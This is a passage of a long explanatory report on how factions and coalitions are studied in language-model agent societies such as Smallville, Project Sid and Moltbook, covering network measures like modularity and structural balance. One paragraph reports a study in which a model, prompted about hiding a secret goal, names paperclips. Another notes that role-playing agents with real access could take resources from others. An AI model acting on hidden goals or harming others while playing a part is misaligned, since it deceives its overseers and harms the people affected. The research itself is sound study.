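# Factions and coalitions in large societies of language-model agents

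## What agent societies are and what counts as a faction

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, with a memory and a set of actions, so that it can keep acting without a human prompting each step. An agent society is a population of such agents that share a world or a network and can affect one another over time. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built agent societies ranging from a cartoon town with 25 inhabitants to social networks with very large numbers of accounts. Observers have reported tribes, parties, rulers and laws in these societies. A faction is a subgroup whose members favour one another over others in the same society, or act together against them. The main dispute is whether factions appear because the agents gain something by them or because the models are continuing a familiar kind of story.

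### How one agent works

A large language model continues text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the tokens so far. Developers train it to do this on a vast body of human writing. The text it receives is the prompt. The model keeps no record between calls, so software has to put anything the agent should "remember" back into the prompt. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary code around the model that assembles the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools, keeps the agent's state and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing.

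Each agent usually has a persona, which is the character, traits and goals written in its prompt. The designers of the world also fix a list of actions each agent can take. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world, each agent picks one action per turn, such as moving, giving or taking energy, writing a lasting text or reproducing. It can also send a message to nearby agents along with that action. The software offers only actions that are currently possible, so an agent cannot give energy to another that is out of range.

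The best-known early design is that of Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who filled a small video-game town, Smallville, with 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT. Every agent had a memory stream, a dated list of plain-English records of what it had seen and done. The full list was too long for the prompt, so a formula chose which records to include:

score = recency + importance + relevance

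Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the record. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is made; tidying a room got 2 and asking a crush out got 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales each quantity from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight and puts the highest-scoring records into the prompt. When enough important events have accumulated, usually two or three times a game day, the model also writes "reflections", which are general conclusions drawn from recent records. These go into the same list.

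A single turn shows how the parts work together. At 4:56 pm on 13 February, John Lin, a pharmacist, is home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The harness searches John's memory for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. It finds that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while he thinks. It then gives the model a summary of these memories, along with John's description, the time and the observation, and prompts it to decide whether John should react. The model generates a reaction in which John asks Eddy about the composition. The harness rewrites John's plan from that minute on and calls the model again for John's opening words. It treats this greeting as a new event for Eddy, with a separate search and model call. The conversation is a series of text completions, each based on what the search retrieved.

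The search can miss relevant memories, which matters for groups. Another agent, Tom, recalled that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but was not sure there was a party. An agent with this kind of memory may also fail to recall a feud or a promise.

### What spread through Smallville

Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph for each agent, and the software stored each phrase as one of the agent's first memories. The agents therefore began with marriages, friendships and opinions. John, for example, believed that his neighbour Sam Moore was a kind man. The researchers also seeded the society with three facts: Isabella Rodriguez, who ran a cafe, wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party; Maria Lopez had a crush on Klaus Mueller; and Sam was standing for mayor.

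The rest came through conversation. Isabella invited customers and friends as she met them, and Maria helped decorate the cafe and invited Klaus. Over two game days, the number of agents who knew about the party rose from one to 13 of the 25, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight. The researchers confirmed every case by finding the dialogue in which the agent had heard the news. The share of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. In interviews afterwards, three of the absentees cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never included the party in their plans for the day.

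This is good evidence that news can spread among agents and that a handful of them can meet at an agreed place and time, but it is not evidence that they form factions. The town was a poor place to look for factions because its agents were too polite, which Park and colleagues attributed to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it did not suit her character.

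The mayoral race came closest to politics. In one printed exchange, John tells a visitor that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. In another, Tom tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam and thinks him out of touch. The paper does not establish that the two exchanges happened at the same time, so Tom may have changed his mind, or John may have claimed an agreement that never existed. The reported measurements cover who knew of Sam's candidacy but not how anyone voted, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

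Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for agent societies in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They require agents with objectives of their own that they can pursue against others, shared rules, independent decision-making, and a large population with lasting interaction. No full agent society exists yet by that standard, and Smallville fails it because the town is too small and its agents shared cooperative goals. The looser definition is more useful for comparing cases, but the requirement about objectives matters for factions, because agents that want nothing at one another's expense have little reason to take sides. If they take sides anyway, the cause is probably the persona or the story.

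### Community, faction, coalition and institution

Reports on agent societies often use "group" to mean four different things. One is a network community, a set of agents more densely linked to one another than to the rest, such as six agents in a town who eat at the same cafe and talk mostly to one another. Software can find such clusters from a list of messages, and a score called modularity measures how sharply they stand out. Agents may be linked without being close. In Smallville, Klaus met his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang more often than anyone else, so a count of contacts would make Wolfgang his closest associate, but the two only passed in the corridor. When the researchers let Klaus's agent draw on its reflections, it chose Maria, who shared his interest in research, as the person to spend an hour with.

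The six become a faction if they begin to sell food to one another at a fair price and overcharge everybody else. James Madison, in *Federalist 10* (1787), described a faction as citizens moved by "some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of other citizens. The definition at the head of this section is broader, since a group only has to favour its own members, but it keeps Madison's essential requirement that the group treat outsiders differently.

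A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate their actions to gain something they could not gain separately. The six form one if they pool their votes to elect a mayor whom none of them could elect alone. Members of a coalition need not like or even prefer one another, and it can dissolve the next day. Lee and colleagues point to market experiments in which agents with competing profit goals came to divide the markets between them without being told to. Rival sellers who each stay in their own part of the market can all charge more, so they gain from coordinating even without group loyalty. Conversely, a faction can persist even though its members gain nothing from it.

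An institution is harder to define. In everyday speech, the word covers conventions, rules, rituals and organisations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Institutions*. The sociologist Jonathan Turner, quoted in the entry's *Notes to Social Institutions*, defines it in terms of positions, roles, norms and values that organise relatively stable patterns of activity. The office of mayor is an institution if the town keeps obeying whoever holds it after a particular mayor has left. A text that announces a rule is only an attempt to establish one. Late in one *TerraLingua* run, an agent left an artifact titled "command beacon", which told all beings to report to the map square (0,6). Before calling that a law, one would want to know whether agents went there, whether they went because of the text, and whether anything happened to those who stayed away.

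### Why one transcript supports two readings

Suppose an agent posts a call for the northern farms to unite against the tax collector. The post could be strategy or role-play, and it would read the same either way. It would be strategy if the agent were acting on records showing that the tax is draining its stores and that three farms together could refuse to pay. Role-play means words or acts that fit a character or story, whether they help or harm the agent. The post would be role-play if the agent wrote it because the prompt contains farmers, a tax and a collector, and such passages tend to continue with a call to unite.

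Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the second reading should be the usual one for dialogue systems. The novels, screenplays and news articles in the training text contain many characters and plots, and a suitable prompt can lead the model to play one, such as the rejected lover or the rogue AI. Their argument concerns models before fine-tuning, and they leave open how much later training changes this. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the argument to finished assistants, which they see as one refined character among the many that a model can simulate. In one of their examples, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with a half-sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock goal of a misaligned AI. They find it extremely implausible that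 training had rewarded that goal, but they are unsure how complete their account is. As Shanahan and colleagues note, an agent with access to email or a bank account can cause real losses while playing a part, so a faction that is only role-playing could still deprive other agents of resources.

The same doubt applies to experiments that involve no drama. In one study of social conventions, pairs of agents chose between two letters, earning 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Whole populations settled on one letter. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models a description of the game. Most correctly identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many also predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might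 be reproducing published findings from their training data.

The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), found in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models interpreted the game as having two players. If every pair had kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. A memorised rule to keep the winning letter also does not predict that small committed minorities would overturn settled conventions, or that some populations of Llama 3.1 agents would switch conventions without such a minority, yet both happened.

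The reply is convincing for that game, largely because the two letters are interchangeable, so no prior text could tell the agents which one would win. Experiments on factions rarely have this safeguard, because stories about tribes, rebellions and elections have familiar endings in which the oppressed rise, the strong man takes over, or the village picks a leader. The paper also reports informal trials of another game, the ultimatum game, in which most models generated explanations that cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

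### Four checks

Transcripts alone are not enough to decide between the readings, so this report applies four checks of its own to the cases that follow. These checks are not an established standard in the field.

A group or its rule can be seeded by a persona that names a tribe, software that forces agents to obey a winner, or an operator who intervenes partway through. Users of Smallville could speak to an agent as its "inner voice", and when one told John to run against Sam, John ran and told his family. In a log that began the next morning, his candidacy would look spontaneous. Barrie and Törnberg raise a similar objection to the letter game, where the code cut each agent's list of options down to the last successful match. The experimenters answer that this rule is a standard part of the game and works only on single pairs. Seeding doesn't invalidate a result, but it limits what can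 be credited to the agents. In Smallville, the agents handled the invitations to a party and attended it, but the idea for the party was seeded.

One test of a faction is whether membership changes what agents will sacrifice as well as what they say. Agents can declare an alliance in a few words, so stronger evidence is that they give away energy, refuse a profitable trade or vote against their own interest. Smallville offers a small example of speech and action differing: four agents said they were interested in the party but never planned to go.

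If agents are acting for advantage, their behaviour should change when the payoffs change but not when only the labels do. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested the effect of labels on single agents. They built three investigation games with the same stages, types of action and limits, and presented one as a disease outbreak, one as an IT fault and one as a theft in a mansion. Over 1,890 sessions with three models, the story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in reading, talking and testing than the agent's persona did. Agents talked more in the outbreak game and ran more tests in the mansion game, and in each of these games the favoured action was associated with lower success in two of the three models. Agents read more documents in the IT game, the only one where the favoured action was associated with higher success. The study did not involve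 groups, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them, but it shows how strongly a label can steer an agent against its own score. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies a related method to social norms, removing components of the agents in a public goods game to see which ones the norm depends on.

One test is whether the pattern exceeds a null model, a randomised version that shows what would appear without the claimed effect. Park and colleagues report the rise in acquaintance without such a baseline. Twenty-five agents who wandered a small town at random for two days and greeted everyone they met would also end up knowing one another, so we can't tell from the figure whether the agents formed friendships or were just near each other.

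Outsiders can seldom run all four. The owner of a simulation can read the prompts, change the payoffs and run it again. On an open platform such as Moltbook, a social network for agents, the public can see posts and votes but not the instructions behind them. Lee and colleagues conclude that such traces alone cannot show how much of an agent's behavior came from its own decisions rather than its user's.

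## Finding factions in records of interaction

An agent society produces a log of events such as "A replied to B" or "C attacked D". Analysts can turn this log into a graph, with agents as points and selected events as links, and then look for groups in it. This method can handle far more events than anyone could read, and it works on platforms where outsiders cannot see the agents' prompts. The calculations are standard, but some of the analyst's choices can make a false group appear or hide a real one.

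### From a log to a network

The analyst first decides which events count as links. Different choices can produce different networks from the same log, and those networks may contain different groups.

| Event | Direction of the link | Sign | What the link records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | From the replier to the agent answered | Unknown until someone reads the text | Attention, friendly or hostile |
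| Trade | Usually both ways | Positive | An exchange, perhaps only business |
| Attack | From attacker to victim | Negative | Hostility |
| Vote | From voter to candidate | Positive or negative | Support or opposition |
| Declared tie | From the agent that declares it | Positive or negative | A statement the agent may not act on |

A link can also carry a weight, such as the number of replies or the amount of energy given. Hou and Ji (2026) used a typical method in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*. They drew a link from each commenter to the agent whose comment it answered, or to the agent that wrote the post if it answered no comment. They dropped agents' replies to themselves and weighted each link by the number of replies. For measures that ignore direction, they merged the two links between a pair of agents into one and added the weights.

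A network built from a month of records will obscure an alliance that lasts only a few days, while a network for each day may contain too few events to show it. The platform may also limit what researchers can collect. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) could collect at most 100 comments per Moltbook post and no replies to comments, so their network lacks an unknown number of links around the most popular accounts. Moltbook's public data included vote totals but not voters' names, so they could not use votes to map who supports whom.

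### Modularity

Once there is a network, the usual next step is to divide the agents into communities and score the division. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced the standard score, modularity, which one can write as:

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the communities c. The network has m links, and L_c of them have both ends inside community c. An agent's degree is the number of links it has, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of the agents in c. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community, and the second is the share expected by chance. The network has 2m link ends, and d_c of them belong to agents in c, so if the ends were paired at random, both ends of a link would land in c with probability about (d_c/2m)². A division scores well if its communities contain many more links than expected from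 their members' degrees alone.

Suppose a network has six agents in two triangles. A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and a single link joins C to D, so m = 7. Each triangle contains three links, and its degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. With each triangle as a community, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Moving C to the second triangle's community lowers Q from about 0.36 to about 0.12. If all six agents are in one community, it contains every link and every link end, so Q = 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0.

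### How an algorithm finds the communities

There are 203 ways to divide six agents into communities, and a computer could score them all. But the number of divisions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so programs use shortcuts for larger networks. One of the most popular is the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every agent in its own community, then takes the agents one at a time and moves each into whichever community raises the score most. When no single move raises the score, it collapses each community into one point, adds up the links between the points and starts moving again. It stops when it can no longer raise the score. On the six agents, it stops at the two triangles, because merging them would lower the score from 0.36 to 0.

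Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a defect in the Louvain algorithm. Suppose an agent is the only bridge between two halves of a community, and the algorithm moves it elsewhere. The halves may now have no link between them, but the algorithm keeps them under one label if each remaining agent is still in the best community available to it. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Someone looking for factions could report a single faction whose two halves had never exchanged a message, except perhaps through an outsider. Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, can split communities into well-connected parts before it collapses groups of agents into single nodes, and it guarantees that every community it returns is connected.

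Both algorithms have a resolution parameter, which multiplies the chance term in the formula. A higher value produces more, smaller communities. Price and colleagues set it to 2 because the default of 1 had produced a few very large communities. That choice is reasonable, but it means the number of communities in a report depends partly on a value the analyst picked.

### What chance produces

Newman and Girvan warned that their algorithms always return some division, even of a random network with no real communities. They expected the modularity score to separate good divisions from bad ones, and a common rule of thumb treats a score above 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of real communities. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that this rule is unreliable. They considered a random network of 200 points in which each pair had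 a 2% chance of a link. Dividing the points into seven groups at random would put about eight links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one typically has about 36 links inside each group, giving a modularity of roughly 0.5.

The problem is worst in sparse networks, and agent networks are often sparse. If each new agent links to only one existing agent, the network is a tree, and Guimerà and colleagues put its modularity at about 1 − 2/√S, where S is the number of agents. For 10,000 agents that is 0.98, even though no agent in the model prefers any group.

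*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) describes high modularity as a split into "distinct tribes or clusters". It reports a modularity of 0.352 and interprets this as a fairly weak division, but doesn't compare it with the score of a random network. The formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives about 0.35 to 0.55 for a random network of the same size and density, depending on whether the paper's average degree counts each link at one end or at both. The reported score is therefore not evidence of even a weak division into tribes.

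A null model provides the missing comparison. The usual one for modularity is degree-preserving rewiring, which shuffles who is linked to whom while keeping each agent's number of links the same. The program picks two links, such as A–B and D–E, and swaps their ends to make A–E and D–B. It rejects the swap if it would link an agent to itself or duplicate an existing link. According to *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016), Petersen first suggested this move in 1891. After many swaps, the program finds the best communities in the randomized network, records their modularity score, and repeats the whole process hundreds or thousands of times.

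Hou and Ji summarise the comparison as a z-score, which is the observed value minus the average of the shuffled values, divided by their standard deviation. They also estimate a p-value from the share of shuffled networks at least as extreme as the real one. Their Moltbook network was more modular than its shuffled versions.

The six-agent example shows why this step is needed. There are 54 possible networks in which A, B, E and F have two links each and C and D have three. Six of them consist of two triangles joined by a link, and only these score as high as 0.36. That score would therefore occur by chance one time in nine, which is too often to rule out luck, even though the network looks like two obvious camps.

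Beating this null model shows that the grouping is not a by-product of a few very active agents. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) draws the same kind of conclusion about networks with a dense centre, where rejecting the null model shows more than the presence of some points with many links. But the shuffle does not account for where agents were, when they were active or which forum they used, and any of these could produce communities that easily beat the null model.

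### Reciprocity and labels

Modularity ignores the direction of links, so it cannot distinguish friends who help one another from an audience that watches the same speaker. Reciprocity, the share of directed links that are returned, can. If a log contains ten directed links and four of them form two mutual pairs, reciprocity is 0.4. It should be higher among allies, who are likely to return aid and replies, than in an audience writing to a speaker who may never answer.

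Price and colleagues measured a reciprocity of about 1% on Moltbook, but their data omit some replies, which probably explains part of the low figure. If X comments on Y's post and Y answers underneath, the data contain the comment but not the answer, so the exchange looks one-sided. They treat the figure as a lower bound. Low reciprocity would not rule out a faction, since a strong leader's followers may all defer to the leader and get little response.

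Analysts often already suspect what divides the agents, such as a tribe named in the persona, an owner, or the language model each agent runs on. A permutation test checks whether links follow such a label by shuffling the labels while keeping the network fixed. Suppose A, B and C are labelled red and D, E and F blue, and six of the seven links join agents of the same colour. There are 20 ways to give three of the six agents a red label, and two of them put as many links within a colour (the actual labelling and the same split with the colours swapped), so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is weak evidence, but the same pattern can be convincing among twelve agents. With two fully linked groups of six and one link between them, the p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002.

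The shuffle has to control for anything else that could bring agents together. If all the red agents started in the north of the map, they will mostly meet other red agents, and a test that shuffles labels across the whole map will give a significant result even if the agents have no preference for red. Shuffling labels only among agents that started in the same area removes this explanation, as long as each area has agents of both colours. Even then, the test shows only that links correlate with the label. The agents may be responding to the colour itself or to something that goes with it, such as a shared way of writing.

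### Friends, enemies and structural balance

Standard modularity counts every link as a tie, even an attack. Suppose there are two groups of three agents, and each agent is friendly with its own group and has attacked everyone in the other. Every agent is then linked to every other, so an algorithm that ignores the sign of links finds only one block. The true division has a modularity of −0.10, lower than the 0 for putting all six agents in one community.

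The same formula can group enemies together if hostile links are entered as negative numbers. *Partitioning signed networks* (Traag, Doreian and Mrvar, 2018) gives an example with one group of five mutual friends, another of two, and a hostile link between every member of one group and every member of the other. Before rescaling, separating the two groups scores −17 and putting everyone in a single community scores +13, although a higher score is meant to indicate a better division. One remedy is to score friendly and hostile links separately, each against its own chance level, and to look for a division with many friendly links and few hostile ones inside the groups.

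Structural balance theory uses hostile links as well as friendly ones. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that people tend to like those who share their attitude to a third party and dislike those who do not. Cartwright and Harary later turned this into a rule about triads, or sets of three agents. Each friendly link counts as +1 and each hostile link as −1, and a triad is balanced if the product of its three links is +1. Three friends are therefore balanced, as are two friends with a common enemy. A triad is unbalanced if one agent has two friends who are hostile to each other, or if all three are enemies.

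If every agent has a link to every other and all triads are balanced, the society is either one friendly group or two camps whose members are friends with each other and enemies of everyone in the other camp. Any two enemies of a given agent must be friends, since a third hostile link would unbalance the triad. By the same reasoning, any two of its friends must be friends, and each of its friends must be an enemy of each of its enemies. The agent and its friends therefore form one camp, and its enemies, if it has any, form the other. A weaker version of the theory, which Traag and colleagues also describe, accepts triads of three enemies and so allows any number of camps. It is the better choice for a society that might contain several factions.

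Real networks are rarely fully balanced, so researchers measure how far they are from balance. The frustration index is the smallest number of links whose sign must change to balance the network. As *Balance and Frustration in Signed Networks* (2017) points out, calculating it also divides the members into two groups that are friendly inside and hostile to each other. *Unpacking polarization* (2023) uses this approach to find the main division in online communities, looking for the one with the fewest "frustrated" links, which are hostile links within a group or friendly links between groups.

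These measures can disagree. If six triads share one hostile link and all their other links are friendly, a count of triads would show complete disorder because every triad is unbalanced. The frustration index would show almost none, because changing that one link would balance them all. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) review many such disagreements in *Structural balance in complex networks*. In one, two teams applied the same kind of null model to the same data from the website Slashdot but reached opposite conclusions about two of the four types of triad, because they counted mutual links differently. Across the field, the review finds the strongest evidence for balance in triads and the weakest in whole systems.

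A society in which everyone is friends is perfectly balanced, so balance alone does not imply conflict. To support a claim of opposed factions, a balanced network must also have enough hostile links, mostly between the groups. Language models are trained on text that includes the proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", so an agent that sides with its enemy's enemy may only be role-playing.

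### Missed groups and artificial ones

The groups most likely to matter early in a society's history are small, and modularity is a poor way to find them. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy arranged 30 groups of five agents in a ring. Every agent was linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joined each group to the next. Treating each group as its own community, the natural division, gives a modularity of 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs gives 0.888, so a program that maximises modularity will choose the pairs over the correct division.

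The trouble comes from the chance term. In a large network, fewer than one link is expected by chance between two small groups, so one actual link looks like a strong connection and the groups can be merged. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that this can happen to groups with fewer than about √(m/2) internal links, where m is the number of links in the whole network. In a network of 160,000 links, roughly the size of the one Hou and Ji studied, the threshold is about 283. A conspiracy of 24 agents who all talk to one another has 276 internal links, so one message between it and a similar group could cause the two to be merged. Raising the resolution parameter helps recover small groups, but it can also break up large ones.

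A platform's layout can also create communities. Many studies link agents that posted in the same forum, so every poster in a forum is linked to every other. A forum with 1,000 posters produces 499,500 links, even if no poster has read another's posts. If most agents use only one forum, the algorithm will identify the forums as communities and give that division a high score. Price and colleagues reduced the effect by giving less weight to links from large forums, but modularity was still much higher for shared forums (0.65) than for comments (0.30) over the same twelve days. The comment network is the better guide to factions because a comment at least requires one agent to address another.

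Similarity among the members of a group is just as hard to interpret. It may come from homophily, where similar agents link up, or from influence, where linked agents become similar. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates homophily with two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently had injuries, which also change their weight. An observer who knows about the friendship and the weights, but not the injuries, could easily conclude that one student had influenced the other. The paper also describes a second source of error, a shared environment that affects both friends at once.

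Two agents whose personas distrust authority may seek each other out and then both vote against a tax. The records could look the same if one had persuaded the other, or if both had read the same popular post. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that one cannot in general separate homophily, influence and the direct effect of individual traits using records of this kind without strong assumptions. They also showed that simple imitation can make a fixed trait appear to drive choices that have nothing to do with it. If agents that run on the same model mostly talk to one another and copy what they hear, they may end up in the same party even though nothing in the model favours that party.

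The owner of a simulation can test whether agents' votes follow their personas or their neighbours by assigning both at random and running the simulation several times. Researchers who study human societies can seldom do this. On an open platform, the operators choose the personas and the agents or their owners choose the contacts, so it remains unclear which of the two the votes follow.

### From a community to a faction

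In the early 1970s, Wayne Zachary spent two years recording friendships in a university karate club. During that time the administrator and the teacher fell out over fees, and the club split in two. Newman and Girvan ran their algorithms on the friendships from before the split. The division into two communities scored about 0.4. One version of the method put a single person on the wrong side of the later split, and another put everyone on the right side. Network communities can therefore show where a group will split. But without the quarrel, the same network would have had the same score and described two overlapping circles of friends. The circles became factions when members had to choose a side and each circle chose a different one.

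Calling a community of agents a faction requires evidence that its members choose one another over outsiders. In TerraLingua, for example, most gifts of energy could stay inside a group simply because its members live close together. Better evidence comes from cases where an agent has a fellow member and an outsider within range, both short of energy, and has to pick one.

Evidence that a group is a faction must come from different records than the ones used to define the group. If an analyst finds communities by looking at who gives energy to whom, members will give more to one another because that is how they were grouped. In a fair test, the analyst would find the groups from one week's messages and then look at gifts, votes and attacks in the next. The groups should also still appear when the analyst changes the algorithm, resolution setting or time window, because a faction that appears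 at only one setting is more likely to be an artefact.

Even a group that passes these tests may have been seeded, for instance by a single owner who runs all its accounts. Showing that it is also a coalition requires comparing what its members obtain as a group with what the same agents obtain when they cannot coordinate, and a log of a single run does not contain that comparison.

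## The Minecraft towns of Project Sid

Project Sid was a 2024 attempt to build what its makers called an AI civilisation. Altera, a start-up led by the neuroscientist Robert Yang, put groups of agents in the block-building video game Minecraft, with more than 1,000 agents in the largest runs. The agents used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, but press articles kept presenting the project as a case of agents inventing governments and religions by themselves. The project merits close study because Altera repeated most of its experiments, removed parts of the agents to see what changed, and published many of the prompts. The main account is *Project Sid*, by Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues (2024).

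### How PIANO works

Altera wanted agents that could talk, move and plan at the same time. Its design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), divides each agent into ten modules that run at once, including memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution. Some modules call the language model with their own prompts, while reflexes use small, fast networks. All the modules read from and write to a shared record called the Agent State, so a slow module can keep planning while a fast one reacts to a threat.

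Modules that run separately can produce contradictory outputs. In the paper's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module outputs "Sure thing!" while her action module selects exploring, and Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received. PIANO addresses this with a Cognitive Controller, the only module that makes high-level decisions. A filter, or information bottleneck, passes a small part of the Agent State to the controller, which decides what the agent intends to do and sends this intention to the other modules. If Abby intends to hand over the pickaxe, both her reply and her next action are based on that decision.

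The bottleneck also lets the designers shape the society. Ahn and colleagues note that they can make agents highly sociable by always passing social information to the controller. Yang also told the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2025), in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social." Peaceful towns are therefore weak evidence about how language models behave in groups, because Altera prompted the agents to be friendly.

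### Likes and dislikes

The social awareness module lets an agent keep a summary of each agent it meets. In one test, an agent shared a room with three characters. One of them, Lila, spoke to it with affection, then annoyance, then affection again. A language model scored the agent's summaries of her from 0 for hate to 10 for love. Over four repeats, the scores followed Lila's changes of mood, but they no longer did when the researchers removed the module.

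Another experiment tested whether such impressions affect what an agent does. A chef had a limited stock of bread, salmon and chicken to give to four hungry characters, whose feelings towards him ranged from affection to enmity. Over six repeats, he gave more food to those he felt valued him. Acting on such favouritism is part of what makes a faction. But the experimenters had supplied the characters' feelings, the shortage and the chef's power over the food. Favouring some characters also required little sacrifice, since his task was to give the food to somebody. The results do not cover whether the characters he fed repaid him or favoured one another, so they show one agent's preferences rather than a group.

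In the larger runs, 50 agents spent more than four hours, or 12 game days, on a random map. Each had its own written personality and could go anywhere and talk to anyone. The researchers compared two scores for each agent. Its "true" likeability was a language model's rating of its written personality, and its perceived likeability was a rating of what the other agents recorded about it. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81 among the 31 agents that at least five others had formed a view of.

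Removing the social modules made opinions more neutral. On the fitted lines, an agent with a true score of 8 gets a perceived score of about 7.3 if the others have the modules and 5.6 if they do not. An agent with a true score of 2 gets about 5.1 with the modules and 4.6 without them. The agents without the modules could still tell pleasant characters from unpleasant ones, with a correlation of 0.62, but their opinions were weaker. The analysis appears to cover one run of each kind, so chance may account for some of the gap.

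These figures show that agents came to agree about who was pleasant, which indicates shared reputations rather than a division into camps. In a society with factions, opinions of the same agent should split. If half the town rates an agent 9 and the other half 1, its average is 5, the same as for an agent everyone feels neutral about. Ahn and colleagues drew the whole population's feelings as a network with positive and negative links, which provides the data needed to calculate the frustration index and look for opposed groups. Their published analysis covers the agents' likeability, the number of ties each received and how mutual feelings were, but not groups.

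### Roles in a village

In the experiment on specialised roles, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village, with three runs per condition. The agents had identical traits and a common goal, to survive together and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent generated a "social goal", such as farming to secure the food supply. After the run, GPT-4o inferred a role from each set of five goals.

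The agents spread out into farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles. Their actions usually fitted: farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, while guards crafted fences. The researchers measured variety by entropy, for which the standard formula is:

H = −Σ_r p_r log p_r

Here p_r is the share of agents in role r. A group of thirty farmers has an entropy of 0, while a group of ten farmers, ten miners and ten guards has an entropy of 1.58, using base-2 logarithms. Without the social awareness module, the agents' roles were more alike and did not last.

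That comparison is the experiment's best evidence that the agents were dividing the work in response to one another. The module supplies the part of the prompt that describes what the other agents are doing, and an agent that cannot see that ten others are already farming has little reason to mine instead. Removing the module is the kind of test recommended in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026). The paper argues that a pattern alone does not identify the rule that produced it, and that researchers should measure what happens when they intervene on the supposed cause.

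The experimenters also supplied a good deal of the result:

- Every agent's traits said that it was independent, preferred to work alone and let others know what it was doing.
- Every agent began with memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ore and the town hall, which between them suggest several occupations.
- The prompt for social goals told the agent to keep its current goal unless it had none or had already achieved it, which favours lasting roles.
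- The same prompt forbade agents to choose to be builders, although the analysis of actions still lists some.

The agents without the social module also generated social goals, but their roles did not last, so the instruction to keep a goal was probably not enough on its own to make roles last.

Two more sets of villages had the same setup except for the goal, which was to create a military society in one set and an artistic village in the other. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. The agents seem to have taken on roles typical of the kind of place named in the goal. But they may want only what their prompt tells them to want, in which case a new goal changes their payoffs as well as the label. An experiment that kept the goal fixed and made food scarce would help distinguish these explanations, since agents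 that respond to payoffs should turn to farming.

A village with farmers and miners is organised, but the farmers are not acting against the miners. The village might still be a coalition if its specialists produced more together than they could separately, but Ahn and colleagues do not compare the output of villages with and without specialised roles.

### A vote on tax

The experiment on collective rules comes closest to party politics. Each run had 25 ordinary citizens, three influencers and an election manager who handled the paperwork from a remote place. The citizens had different jobs and goals. A written constitution required them to put 20% of their goods in a community chest every tax season.

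A run lasted 20 minutes and followed a fixed timetable:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | Five tax seasons under the original constitution |
| 5 minutes | Citizens and influencers comment on the constitution |
| 6 minutes | The election manager turns the comments into amendments |
| 7 minutes | Citizens vote yes, no or abstain on each amendment |
| 8 minutes | The manager has counted the votes and applied the amendments that passed |
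| 10 minutes | All agents receive the new constitution |
| 10 to 20 minutes | Five more tax seasons |

All three influencers in a run were on the same side. The researchers tested both sides under three conditions: full agents with a constitution they could amend, full agents with a frozen constitution, and stripped-down agents with an amendable one. They ran each combination four times, for a total of 24 runs.

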